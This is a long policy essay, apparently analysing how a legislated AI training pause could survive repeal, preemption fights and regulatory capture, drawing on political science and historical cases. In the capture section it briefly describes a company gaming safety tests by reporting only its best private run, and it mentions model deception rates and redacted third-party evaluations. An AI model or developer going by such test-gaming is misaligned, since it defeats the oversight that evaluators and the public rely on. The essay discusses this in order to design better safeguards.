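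The federal ban on assault weapons shows both sides of this bargain. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit. The House had first approved it by 216 votes to 214, so a permanent ban might well have failed. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but then rejected the whole bill. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired in September. Polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it, and President Bush had said he would sign a renewal. But because the ban would lapse unless Congress renewed it, gun-rights groups didn't need to win a vote for repeal.

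A law can lapse even when hardly anyone opposes it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share cyberattack information with the government, expired in the autumn of 2025 during a dispute over government funding. Congress then revived it temporarily. A draft AI bill from June 2026 would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

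Sunset clauses also force legislators to review a law, which is useful when the facts change as quickly as they do in AI. Two years of safety research could show that a limit was far too strict, or that it applied to the wrong systems. A fixed date helps a diffuse public. Donors and volunteers can't follow every committee meeting, but they can prepare for a vote they know is coming, and journalists will cover it. Companies can prepare too, but they would have been lobbying anyway.

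Barnett's worry that a pause might never end is another argument for an expiry date. If researchers learned to control advanced systems but Congress was too divided to act, an open-ended pause could delay new medicines for years without making anyone safer. This danger is greater for bans that no industry wants to lift. Under an AI pause, companies would bring Congress any reassuring evidence they had. But they might stop if the pause protected them from new competitors, and then an expiry date would be more useful than their lobbying.

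### Conditions, triggers and supermajorities

A pause with conditions can work like one that expires or one that lasts until repealed, depending on what happens if nobody acts. If it lasts until an agency certifies that developers can control more capable systems, then delay, deadlock or an unfilled post keeps it in force. If it ends unless the agency certifies every year that the danger remains, any of these would end it. Both versions depend heavily on who judges the evidence and how independent they are of the industry.

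Congress has used defaults before to overcome concentrated interests. Everyone gains a little when the government closes a military base it doesn't need, but the town around the base loses a lot, and its representatives fight to keep it open. Starting in the late 1980s, Congress had independent commissions choose which bases to close. Once the president had approved a commission's list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the whole list. All five rounds of closures took effect. An AI pause could use the same method. A scientific commission would recommend every two years whether to extend the pause, and its recommendation would take effect unless Congress voted it down.

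Legislators could also include automatic triggers that end the pause when developers pass a defined set of safety tests, or that tighten the compute limit as algorithms improve. Supporters would then not have to win a new vote each time the technology changed. But Congress can switch off a trigger as easily as it can amend any other law. The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 orders automatic spending cuts when new legislation adds to the deficit, and Congress has repeatedly passed exemptions to prevent them. A trigger is most likely to hold when its effects are gradual and there is no deadline to alert the people who would lose from it.

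Congress can't secure a pause by writing a two-thirds vote for repeal into an ordinary statute, because one Congress can't bind the next. A later majority could repeal the requirement along with the pause. The Senate's 60-vote rule gives a pause some of the same protection for as long as senators keep the rule. A binding two-thirds requirement would take a constitutional amendment, which is much harder to pass than the pause itself.

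Some states allow stronger protection. In California, the legislature can't amend a law that voters passed by initiative unless the initiative permits it. Uber and its allies used this rule in their 2020 ballot measure on drivers, which requires a seven-eighths majority for the legislature to amend it. Supporters of a state-level pause could do the same, but this would also make drafting errors very hard to correct. An agreement between countries would add diplomatic consequences to ending the pause, though withdrawing is usually easy.

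As a compromise, Congress could pass a pause with a five-year term and special rules that guarantee a vote on renewal in both chambers before it expires. The pause could still end, but its opponents would have to vote against it in public. House leaders could not let it lapse without a vote, the way they did with the assault weapons ban, unless a majority first voted to set the special rules aside.

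### The fight over state AI laws

A dispute over state laws has been testing the status quo advantage in AI policy since 2025. Several states regulate AI developers, and much of the industry wants federal law to override those state laws, known as preemption. The state laws are the existing policy, so the industry has to win a change, as it would under a pause.

The AI industry has not so far persuaded Congress to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again by November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but that did not become law either. President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025, described in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can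 Erase State AI Laws* (2026), set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no power to do this.

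ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. But the pressure may have worked in Colorado, which had one of the most ambitious laws. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a version based on notices, and Governor Jared Polis signed the change in May. According to Broadband Breakfast, the privacy group complained that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements". We can't say how much the lawsuits mattered, because the legislature had already amended the law once before replacing it, but the industry still got more from this one legislature than from two years of effort in Congress.

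The main proposal in Congress has also been moving away from what the industry wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as setting uniform standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could not add new obligations for developers in those areas. After Democrats won the midterms, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does.

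Starting in January, neither side can easily pass the federal law it wants. Democrats will control the House, so a broad override of state laws is unlikely to pass. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that strict federal rules would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. If Congress passes nothing, state laws remain in force.

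This is encouraging for supporters of a pause, but state AI laws are easier to defend than a pause would be. Most of them require disclosures and safety plans, which cost companies very little compared with a halt to training. They also have defenders in office, including Republicans such as Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who want to protect their states' power to regulate. A federal pause would have no such group behind it. State pauses might help protect it if Congress allowed them, because companies would then have to get those laws overridden as well as the federal one repealed.

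The three-year limit in the Obernolte-Trahan proposal is a sunset clause that would work against the industry, since states would regain their powers unless Congress acted again. Fiefia still objects to it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a conference on 1 December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also has reason to doubt that states would regain their powers after three years. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Internet companies kept asking for extensions, and Congress kept granting them until 2016, when it made the ban permanent.

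## How a policy creates its own defenders and opponents

A pause, like the ban on internet taxes, would be easier to keep if some organised groups stood to lose when it ended. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a policy, once in force, affects who organises for and against it.

### How laws change politics

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, distinguishes two kinds of policy feedback. One kind, resource effects, comes from the money, powers and incentives that a policy provides. For example, veterans of the American Civil War organised to demand better pensions after Congress had begun to make them more generous. In countries where unions ran the unemployment funds, workers had a private reason to join, and union membership rose quickly and stayed high.

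People also make commitments that depend on a policy. In the United States, current workers pay for the pensions of current retirees. Replacing this system with private savings would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' retirement and its own, which is partly why President Reagan could not restructure public pensions. Britain's earnings-related scheme was less mature because governments had kept changing course, and Margaret Thatcher shifted much more of the system towards private pensions.

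A policy has interpretive effects when people learn from it about their own interests. Pierson draws here on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, who argued that voters respond to a policy only if they notice a result and can trace it to something the government did. A manufacturer knows that a tariff raises its profits, but few shoppers blame trade policy for high prices. An AI developer would notice the costs of a pause and know exactly which law had stopped its next model, but voters wouldn't notice the main benefit, a disaster that didn't happen.

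A policy can also organize its opponents. The US regulations of the early 1970s covered many industries at once, and David Vogel found that this made executives more aware of their common interests. They founded or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce. A pause that restricted chips, data centers and software together might unite companies that now disagree about AI regulation.

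Pierson warned that most research on policy feedback consisted of individual cases where it had occurred, so nobody knew how common it was. Freitas-Groff found no sign of it in close referendums. Supporters of a pause therefore can't count on defenders appearing once it is law.

### Why many laws fail to win defenders

Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, ask why policy feedback so often fails. Sometimes a policy's benefits are too small to win it defenders. The Model Cities program of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities, but to win votes, its sponsors made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total funding. No city received enough money to make the program worth fighting for, and the government merged it into another program a few years later.

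A policy's benefits can also come too late to win it defenders. American workers began paying Social Security tax in 1937, but the original law promised no monthly pensions until 1942. Congress fixed this in 1939 by moving the first payments up to 1940, making them more generous and covering surviving family members. It strengthened the program again in 1950. Democrats, who had created Social Security, controlled Congress both times. Supporters of a pause might not have that long to correct a badly drafted definition.

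When supporters don't repair or explain a law, opponents can shape how the public understands it. In 1988 Congress voted by a large majority to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and to charge the richest beneficiaries up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

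A narrow vote is another warning sign. Patashnik and Zelizer cite Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan's finding that the more legislators vote against a law, the more likely a later Congress is to amend it. An amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. But in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Maltzman and Shipan also found that laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones, which can write the text they want and protect it.

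This makes it hard for supporters of a pause to choose between a party-line law and a bipartisan one. If Democrats passed it alone, they could write a consistent law, but nearly half of Congress would have voted against it. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik cites research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead showing that Congress is more likely to repeal a law backed by one party than one backed by half of each. A bipartisan pause might therefore be less likely to be repealed but more likely to be amended. Avoiding repeal would achieve little if an amendment raised the limit on training so far that it no longer stopped anyone.

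### Companies that invest around a law

*Policy Persistence*, by the economists Coate and Morris (1995; final version 1999), points out a gap in the usual explanation that interest groups keep policies alive. A group strong enough to keep a policy should have been strong enough to get it in the first place, so something about having the policy must make the group willing to pay more for it.

The proposed explanation is that companies invest in response to a policy. Suppose a software company earns $10 million a year from ordinary products. Monitoring data centers for illegal training would earn it $13 million a year under a pause, but only $7 million without one. Switching in either direction costs $2 million.

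Before the company changes business, another year of the pause is worth $1 million to it. It would earn $11 million if the pause continued, after paying the $2 million cost of changing, and $10 million if the pause ended. Once it has changed, another year is worth $5 million, because it would earn $13 million if the pause continued and $8 million if the pause ended and it paid to change back. The company would now spend up to five times as much on lobbying to keep the same law. The increase in the pause's value to the company is always twice the cost of changing, so a pause would benefit most from investments that are expensive to reverse.

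Coate and Morris assume that only this company lobbies, and they say their theory depends on this assumption, which seriously limits how well it applies here. A thousand such monitoring companies would have $5 billion at stake in total, and each could leave the lobbying to the others. The hypothetical AI company from earlier, with $200 billion to gain from ending a pause, could outspend them all. AI companies have also invested around a policy, the present freedom to train, and they did so before the monitoring companies invested around a pause.

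Coate and Morris also show that politicians may reject a temporarily useful policy because they correctly expect it to outlast its purpose. A senator who wanted a two-year pause but shared Barnett's fear of an endless one could vote against it for this reason, and every company that promised to invest in monitoring would make that fear more reasonable.

### Airlines, taxes and CFCs

Three reforms that took something valuable from organised industries had different fates.

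From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. By the early 1970s, the board seemed to have no purpose except running a cartel, according to *What Makes Reform Happen?*. Senator Edward Kennedy held critical hearings in 1975, and President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the board in 1977. Kahn began to loosen the rules before Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. Most large airlines had opposed deregulation, though United supported it.

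The act closed the board at the end of 1984, so airlines that wanted their protection back had no agency to ask. According to *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman's review of Patashnik's 2008 book on the subject, carriers that had depended on regulation also went bankrupt, new airlines appeared, and companies invested in route systems that suited open competition. Of the old carriers, Braniff stopped flying in 1982 and Pan Am and Eastern in 1991, and the airlines that survived had built their businesses around the new rules.

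The Tax Reform Act, which President Reagan signed in October 1986, cut the top personal income tax rate from 50% to 28% and closed many tax breaks to pay for the cut. Its supporters included the Republican chairman of the Senate's tax committee, Bob Packwood, and his Democratic counterpart in the House, Dan Rostenkowski. The Senate approved the final version by 74 votes to 23, so a narrow vote can't explain what happened next.

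Patashnik and Zelizer blame the political process, which the act did not change. The same committees wrote tax bills under the same rules, and companies could still lobby them and fund campaigns. Anyone who lost a tax break could ask for a new one the next year. George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, supported new corporate tax breaks as president. The act had abolished the tax advantage for capital gains, but by 1997 Congress had restored a large one. Still, part of the reform survived, since the top rate has never returned to 50%.

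Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end it, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for years, but it began supporting international limits in 1986 and promised in March 1988 to stop making the chemicals.

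DuPont and its competitors were developing substitutes called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which cost more than CFCs and would sell well only if CFCs left the market. Once the companies had built factories for the substitutes, they had a reason to want the phase-out enforced, much as Coate and Morris's theory predicts. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, which made it harder for other producers to undercut these companies.

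DuPont probably had motives besides profit. Its promise came days after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning. CFCs also accounted for only about 2% of its sales, so DuPont could give them up more easily than OpenAI could give up more capable models.

### How much the three cases prove

Airline deregulation closed an agency, brought in new competitors and visibly lowered fares for travellers all at once, so we can't tell from this case alone which change mattered most. The three cases are also too few to rule out other explanations. For example, tax law may erode more easily because Congress changes it so often.

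*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) argues, according to its publisher's summary, that lasting reforms often unleash the "creative destructiveness" of market forces. The airline case is least like a pause in this respect. Deregulation allowed companies to do something profitable, so competition carried it further without anyone enforcing it. Under a pause, competition would keep giving companies reasons to break or end the policy, because it would forbid profitable work.

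CFCs are a better comparison because governments also banned a profitable product. But refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and didn't care which chemical cooled it. An AI company can't offer a harmless substitute that does everything a more capable general model would do. Existing models and specialised systems could meet only some of the demand.

Reforms can also last only in part. Kelman, who helped lead changes to federal purchasing in the 1990s, accepts Patashnik's mixed verdict on them. The changes closed a forum where companies contested technology contracts, and won support from civil servants and new suppliers. But the old interest groups survived, and members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing a purchasing scandal than from praising a good purchase. An AI pause could similarly win loyal support from some officials and businesses while leaving most of its opposition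 in place.

### What a pause would leave in place

A training ban would leave the AI companies that oppose it with their products, lobbyists and data centers. The companies might break up the teams that train frontier models, which would be harder to reassemble after several years. That would be the closest parallel to the airlines' reorganisation. But the companies could also keep the teams on permitted research, ready to resume training.

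The new department in the Sanders-Casar bill would also have to work alongside older agencies with other aims. Patashnik and Zelizer call this "layering" and warn that it can produce conflicts that undermine a reform. The Pentagon wants more capable AI for defense, for example, and the Commerce Department promotes American technology exports. Congress could transfer some of their powers to the new department, but each agency has allies on the committees that would have to approve the change.

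Supporters would also struggle to prove that the pause was working. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that it is hard to build a broad coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even when they do a lot of good. After the year-2000 computer bug caused little trouble, many people concluded that fixing it had been unnecessary. Patashnik and Zelizer similarly expect opponents of the Dodd-Frank Act to present it as a response to a crisis long past.

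The department could make the danger more visible by regularly publishing test results for existing models. If a model helped testers plan a cyberattack, journalists would have something to report and legislators would have evidence that a stronger model might be more dangerous. But the department would have to publish reassuring results too, or people would stop trusting it. Several years of reassuring results could turn the public against the pause, perhaps with good reason.

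### The groups that could gain a stake

Companies that evaluate AI models would have a financial reason to prefer compulsory testing to a full halt, which would leave them no new frontier models to test. If each evaluation cost $5 million, a licensing system that reviewed 20 models a year would bring them $100 million annually. If Congress replaced the halt with such a system, the evaluators would become a strong lobby for testing, which might be worth having even though it wouldn't have preserved the pause.

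Safety researchers' aims are much closer to those of the pause, and they might also get more public money under it. Their influence would depend on whether legislators trusted their judgment. Opponents would point out that a researcher whose grant lasts until the problem is solved has a reason to keep calling it unsolved. Many of the best-informed researchers also work for AI companies and own shares in them, so they would lose money by defending a long halt.

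Compliance companies would sell audits, legal advice and equipment for monitoring chips. They are the businesses most likely to make the investments that Coate and Morris describe, but they gain from complicated rules whether or not those rules make anyone safer. If Congress let companies resume training in return for filing more reports, auditors might be better off than under the pause.

Workers would keep jobs they might otherwise have lost, but that benefit is almost as hard to see as a prevented disaster. Congress could add one they would notice. A 5% levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $5 billion a year. If Congress divided this among 250 million adults, each would get $20, which would repeat the mistake of Model Cities. If it went to 500,000 people who had lost work to existing AI, each would get $10,000 and have a good reason to organise.

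But these people would be defending the payment rather than the pause. If AI revenue doubled after the pause ended, the levy would raise twice as much, so they might support repeal. Congress could prevent this by ending the payments when the pause ended. The companies might then offer to replace the payments themselves for $5 billion a year, which a company with $200 billion at stake could easily consider worthwhile.

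Makers of permitted AI could come closest to playing DuPont's role. A company that sells a specialised system for reading medical scans might lose its customers if a more capable general model could do the job for less. Every year of the pause would let it hire more people, sign more hospitals and invest more in a product that depended on the pause. Such companies would have more to spend than safety groups and could show legislators patients who were benefiting from AI under the pause. But Google and other large developers make both specialised and general systems, and probably expect to earn much more from the general ones.

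### Whether they would defend the purpose

If Congress allowed training to resume but kept the department, the audits, the research grants and the payments to workers, evaluators and auditors would have little to complain about. Those with the most reason to object would be people who fear a catastrophe and companies whose products a better model would replace.

Even these companies, like Yandle's bootleggers, might defend only the parts of the pause that suited them. The chemical companies that sold HFCs had good reason to support the end of CFCs, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to reduce them until 2016, when the producers already had newer refrigerants to sell. Likewise, a maker of specialised AI might want a strict ban on general models and a broad definition of "specialised". If its own systems became dangerous as they grew, lobbying for that definition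 would work against the purpose of the pause, even though the company had profited from the pause.

Legislators could tie the groups' interests more closely to the purpose of the pause. For instance, they could fund evaluators to study existing models, so that the evaluators' income didn't depend on new ones.

Opponents of a pause might try to weaken its defenders before attacking the pause itself. *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon* found that laws promoted by conservative networks in several American states caused large and lasting falls in the membership and revenue of public-sector unions. Public employees also became less active in politics. A hostile Congress could similarly cut the grants for safety research and monitoring first, then attack the pause once fewer people had jobs that depended on it.

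### Backlash

Theories of policy feedback may be too optimistic because they come from a calmer period. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, notes that conservatives made no effort to repeal Medicare after it was enacted in 1965, whereas the Affordable Care Act of 2010 faced a ten-year battle. He analysed 1,932 New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned a backlash over domestic policy. In the 1960s most of these articles concerned civil rights, but by the 2010s they also covered health, trade, immigration and many other subjects. The measure is rough because it depends on whether journalists use the word "backlash", and the years with the most articles were still 1964 and 1966.

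*Countermobilization* (Patashnik 2023) develops these ideas into a theory of when backlash occurs. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of the book, opponents need a motive, the means to organise, and opportunities to find sympathetic officials. AI companies would have all three under a pause, and they could take their case to Congress, the president, the courts and the states.

SoRelle questions whether "backlash" is the right word for interest groups protecting their money, since they do that all the time. She finds the idea more useful when people fear losing status. That fear could matter for a pause too, because many AI researchers see their work as a service to humanity. A law that made continuing it punishable by 20 years in prison might anger even those who own no shares in AI companies.

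Patashnik also advises reformers to divide their opponents. In a 2020 Washington Monthly article, he praised a proposal to limit methane pollution because oil and gas companies with low emissions might support it against dirtier competitors. A training ban that left existing services alone could divide AI companies in the same way.

A pause could also provoke a backlash from the public. One of Patashnik's examples is a federal rule from the 1970s that stopped new cars from starting until people in the front seats had buckled their seat belts. Drivers had to deal with the device every time they got into a new car, and Congress abolished the requirement in 1974, about a year after the first of these cars went on sale. A cap on computing that made chatbots slow or expensive would likewise annoy people every time they used one, while a ban on training wouldn't take away anything they already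 had.

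## Capture of the agency that runs the pause

Companies that can't persuade Congress to repeal a pause can try to influence the officials who apply it. If the new department in the Sanders-Casar bill granted charters too easily, frontier development could resume without any change to the law.

### What counts as capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, say regulatory capture requires both an outcome that harms the public interest and industry influence that produces it. If an agency approves a dangerous model only because its staff misread a test, industry hasn't captured it. A company that lobbies hard for approval and fails hasn't captured the agency either.

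An agency can consult companies without being captured by them. Companies know more about their systems than anyone else does, and Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. A company can also persuade an agency with good evidence. If it shows that a safety test mostly produces false alarms, and independent researchers get the same result, the agency should drop the test, even if the company makes billions from the decision. Bribery can lead to capture, but capture doesn't require a crime, since an official may favour the industry without receiving anything and sincerely believe the decision is right.

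Many people in AI debates use "regulatory capture" more narrowly, to mean rules that big companies want because they keep out small ones. David Sacks used it this way when he accused Amodei of seeking it. A captured agency could keep out small companies by chartering only the established labs, but it could also be too lenient with everyone.

### Why agencies drift toward the industries they regulate

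The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that agencies have a life cycle. Congress creates an agency after a long campaign against some abuse. The young agency is eager but inexperienced, and the industry has better lawyers. Once the public and Congress lose interest, the agency deals mainly with the companies and learns to avoid conflict with them. In old age it mainly protects them. If this is right, a pause agency would be most vulnerable after attention had faded, as Downs's cycle also implies. But Bernstein's stages have no fixed length, and some agencies skip the youthful stage, as with the Civil Aeronautics Board, whose protection airlines had wanted from the start.

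In 1971 George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a line that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes. In his account, governments can subsidise an industry, keep out its competitors or fix its prices, and politicians get votes and money in return. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers had many trucks and where railways had less to fear from trucks' competition. The theory doesn't explain well why Congress would halt a rich industry's main activity. It better explains what might happen once a pause began, when established labs could seek charters that newcomers can't get.

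Officials can also come to see the world as the industry does. Wei and colleagues draw on the legal scholar James Kwak, who called this cultural capture. Regulators more readily accept the views of people who belong to their own group, move in the same circles or have higher status. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds that the people qualified to regulate AI often come from the industry, which can produce groupthink about its risks. The agency may also depend on companies for information. This kind of capture could start in a pause agency's first month, when it would need both staff and data, so the people who design the agency should worry about it more than Bernstein's imitators do.

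### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think scholars allege capture too easily. They want scholars to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and that the industry's actions plausibly caused the shift.

Suppose a pause agency lets a company resume training if its latest model tries to deceive testers in no more than one trial in 1,000. Two years later, the agency raises the limit to ten in 1,000. The old limit is a reasonable measure of the public interest if the agency justified it before any company applied. The new limit departs from that interest if no new research shows that the higher rate is safe. Emails showing that a company proposed the new limit, and that officials adopted it over their own scientists' objections, would be good evidence that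 the company caused the change. The company's satisfaction with the new limit would not be enough to show that.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. A pause with the higher limit might still stop the most deceptive models, so its supporters would have reason to keep defending it.

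### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and a foundation, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 interviews), in which companies influence the problems and solutions that policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Most interviewees feared that capture would make rules too weak or prevent them altogether, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors.

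Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample wasn't random, and the counts measure what worried them rather than how well each method works. The experts also said little about enforcement, because no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to hyping technology, and found 249 instances. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU AI Act. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and attempts to evade or reinterpret existing laws. Nearly half the articles contained an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation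 stifles innovation.

The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those the researchers had shared but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people labelled each article, and before they discussed their disagreements, their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles and had nothing in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they can't link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, they recorded many possible causes of capture without showing that any shifted a policy.

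A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses.

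This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research through public comments. But a company can also influence an agency with unpublished data or in a private meeting, and a count of citations misses both. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments changed any decision, but they cite earlier work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

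### One decision, from application to appeal

A pause might let a company resume training once the agency finds that the company's latest model meets certain safety conditions. The company can influence that finding even before it applies, because someone has to decide which tests count. If the agency has no tests of its own, it may adopt the ones companies already use. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the agenda for regulation in this way.

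The company then submits its test results to the agency. A dangerous model might have a one in eight chance of passing the tests by luck. If the company privately runs them five times and reports only the best run, the chance of a pass rises to almost one in two. The agency could prevent this by running the tests itself or requiring a record of every run, but it would still need the company's help to understand how the model was trained.

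Agency staff have to judge the evidence, and few people who haven't worked for an AI lab can do that. One interviewee compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were few credible experts outside the industry. If the agency has three people who understand a training method and the company has 300, the company can answer objections faster than the agency can raise them.

The officials who sign the decision may also want to work in the industry later. Most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, and an AI company can offer several times that. The company doesn't have to promise anyone a job, because officials can see which former colleagues got one. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French digital minister known as a critic of technology companies. He later joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption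 in the EU AI Act that would have helped the company.

If the agency refuses a company's application, the company can sue, complain to the White House or to the committee that sets the agency's budget, and apply again. Critics of an approval have a harder time challenging it, because American courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury rather than a risk that everyone shares. Officials who expect lawsuits only when they refuse have a reason to approve borderline cases. Approvals are also harder to undo, because the company could have trained and copied a new model before anyone found the mistake.

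### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is an example of outsiders depending on a company's data. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free.

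Outsiders can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

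In November, a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

None of this amounts to capture. METR is not a regulator, and Anthropic chose to give it access. Secrecy may serve the public, since a government trying to slow AI down would not want to publish advice on speeding it up. But it also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to share. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a different risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important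 to its conclusions except where noted.

METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that a company risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that it had passed that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

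A pause agency would face similar disputes whenever a decision depended on a number. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9 times, but other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the legal limit were a doubling, whoever chose the method could decide whether the company had exceeded it. Congress could give the agency a right to the data that METR lacked, but trade-secret law would probably still stop it from publishing much of what it saw. Legislators and journalists would then be no better placed than the British committee.

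### Ways to make capture harder

Outside evaluators would give the agency a second opinion. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that private regulators oversee AI companies, while the government supervises perhaps five or ten of these regulators. It concedes that the regulators might help the companies cheat. *Both eyes open* argues that many regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture, but does not claim to have solved the problem. If companies chose their own evaluators, competition could make capture worse, because the most lenient evaluators would get the most business. The agency could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the industry. The evaluator METR is funded by donations, which protects it from the pressure to be lenient to win business, but it still needs companies to give it access.

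Published reasons make a bad decision easier to challenge. American agencies already have to explain their rules, though they may write the explanations more for the courts than for the public. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency running a pause could publish the tests, the results and each change in its standards, and list the kinds of evidence it had to withhold, as METR did. This would also expose a gradual softening like the one critics later saw among bank supervisors after 2018. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough.

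Limits on job moves could stop officials from joining a company they had recently regulated. They would also deter some of the experts the agency needs, unless it compensated them. If ten senior officials left each year and each received $300,000 a year for two years to stay out of the industry, the agency would be paying 20 people at a time, or $6 million a year. That is very little compared with the damage a wrong decision could do, although voters might dislike paying people not to work.

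A public advocate would deal more directly with free riding. Many American states fund an office that represents households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. A similar office for the pause could employ its own engineers and lawyers, see confidential evidence and appeal against approvals. Taxpayers would share the cost, so nobody would have to donate. But Congress could cut the office's budget, and the office would have to hire engineers from the same small pool as everyone else. I would still put this ahead of stricter job rules, because the advocate would have a legal right to object when the agency is wrong.

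### Agencies that say no to avoid blame

An agency can also keep a restriction too long because its officials fear blame. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, resisted repeated pressure from a drug company to approve thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. She became a national hero, while an official who approves a good drug a year early gets no comparable reward.

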